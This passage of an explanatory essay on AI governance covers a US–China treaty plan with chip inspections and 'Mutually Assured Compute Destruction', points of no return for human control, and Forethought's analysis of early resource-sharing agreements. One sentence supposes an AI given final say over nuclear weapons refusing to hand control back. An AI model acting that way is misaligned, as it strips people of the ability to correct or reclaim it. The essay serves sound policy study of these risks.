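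Plan A still has decisive moments, but it spreads them over more than ten years, leaving time for many smaller decisions between them. Under the treaty, the United States and China move almost all AI chips to data centers that both can inspect, and they jointly raise the permitted level of AI. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become dangerous.

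Small differences in growth rates could still decide the outcome even if no one cheats. If AI lets the American economy grow 150% a year and the Chinese economy 100%, the ratio of American to Chinese output grows about ninefold in ten years. The plan therefore confines AI-driven growth to special zones that all parties monitor.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes a plan that keeps AI progress reversible through methods such as "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction", which would presumably put both sides' chips at risk if the deal broke down. The plan hands control to AIs only once people are certain that the AIs share their goals. This handover is probably the hardest step to undo, because an AI with the final say over nuclear weapons could refuse to give it back.

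The plan assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, while other countries follow their own interests. It can therefore show that a safe path may exist, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will take it. One reader of the announcement objected that the plan leaves out an obvious alternative, that the US government takes over the AI companies. Hegseth's threat to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits suggests that this isn't far-fetched. A takeover would be a decisive moment that neither rival had planned for.

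### A point of no return that nobody notices

A point of no return is the last time people could still restore their control without giving up more than they would be willing to. In the insurance example, that point depended on a loss nobody had yet measured. Kulveit and colleagues list such tipping points among the questions researchers still have to answer, and Kasirzadeh says the same about early warning signs. Christiano doubts that people will ever agree on when things went wrong.

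In the game of Chicken, both drivers know roughly when it will be too late to swerve. Parties that lack that shared knowledge have no obvious deadline to race toward, but one may still commit early for fear of missing its last chance.

Suppose a binding commitment made today would be worth 100 to a government. Each year of further thought before committing would add 10, but a commitment made after the point of no return would be worthless. If the government puts the chance of passing that point at 5% a year, it should keep thinking for nine years, until the commitment is worth 190. If it puts the chance at 20%, it should commit now. A government that estimates 20% when the true figure is 5% therefore settles for 100, although waiting nine years would have been worth about 120 on average.

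One advantage of an unknown date is that parties with different guesses will probably commit at different times, so the later ones can see what the earlier ones have done and avoid a collision. This advantage disappears if a frightening event convinces all of them at once that time is short. A report that some AI had begun to improve itself rapidly could do this, even if false.

The same fear can also lead to useful commitments. A legislature worried about losing control might require human judges or a minimum number of human officers in the army. Such rules make it easier to reverse course later, so they are worth having even if the point of no return is far away.

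### Early agreements about the distant future

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) compares them to home insurance, which an owner has to buy before a fire. The paper's question is whether the United States and China should agree, before either gains a decisive strategic advantage, to share future resources.

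In its example, the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Both countries care about how many times larger their share becomes, so going from 10 to 100 units is worth as much to them as going from 100 to 1,000. A country with an even chance of winning would accept a guaranteed 100 units instead of the gamble, because 100 is halfway between 1 and 10,000 on this scale. An agreement can give each country 5,000.

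The gain from an agreement is what remains of the 10,000 units after each side gets just enough to accept:

| Chance that the United States wins | Gain from an agreement | Share of all resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9,800 | 98% |
| 90% | 6,016 | 60% |
| 95% | 3,688 | 37% |
| 99% | 879 | 9% |

Waiting therefore reduces the expected gain. If the odds are even today and will move to either 90% or 10% next year, the gain falls from 9,800 to 6,016 either way.

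This depends largely on how governments value resources. If they cared only about the total amount, the gamble would be worth 5,000.5 units on average, and they would gain nothing from an even split. Overconfidence can also prevent a deal. If each country is 95% sure that it will win, each demands at least 6,310 units, and their combined demands exceed the total available.

An agreement that holds would remove the decisive moment, because neither country could take everything. But negotiating the agreement could become a decisive moment too. If each side had an even chance of taking everything, each would accept a share as small as 1% rather than gamble, so a side that commits first could demand almost 99%. If both commit to demanding 90%, they lose an agreement that would have made both far better off.

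Forethought also considers how to enforce such an agreement once one side is strong enough to break it. The two countries could grow at the same rate and watch each other, or build a joint force run by AI. Each could also put AI in charge of retaliating against violations. Automated retaliation would use the same kind of binding commitment that makes a commitment race dangerous, so the countries would have to agree on the terms before building it.

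A shorter agreement would be easier to sign. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed for a review after 30 years, partly because nobody knew what the continent's resources would be worth. But whichever side is stronger when the agreement expires will get better terms next time, so both may race to be stronger by then. The insurer's staff had the same problem, since they had to bargain again after each step with less to withhold.

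Private deals carry a different risk, because many sales that each matter little can together decide who has control. In the 1990s, Russia gave its citizens equal vouchers for shares of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for almost nothing. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth and control of a large part of the economy.

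People who don't yet understand what AI will be worth could make the same mistake with their claims to future income. Forethought's suggestions include requiring people to show that they understand a deal, letting courts cancel deals that were clearly unwise from the start, and limiting how much anyone can sign away. If nobody could commit more than 10% of their claim, people could still insure one another against bad luck while keeping at least 90% to bargain with once they knew more.
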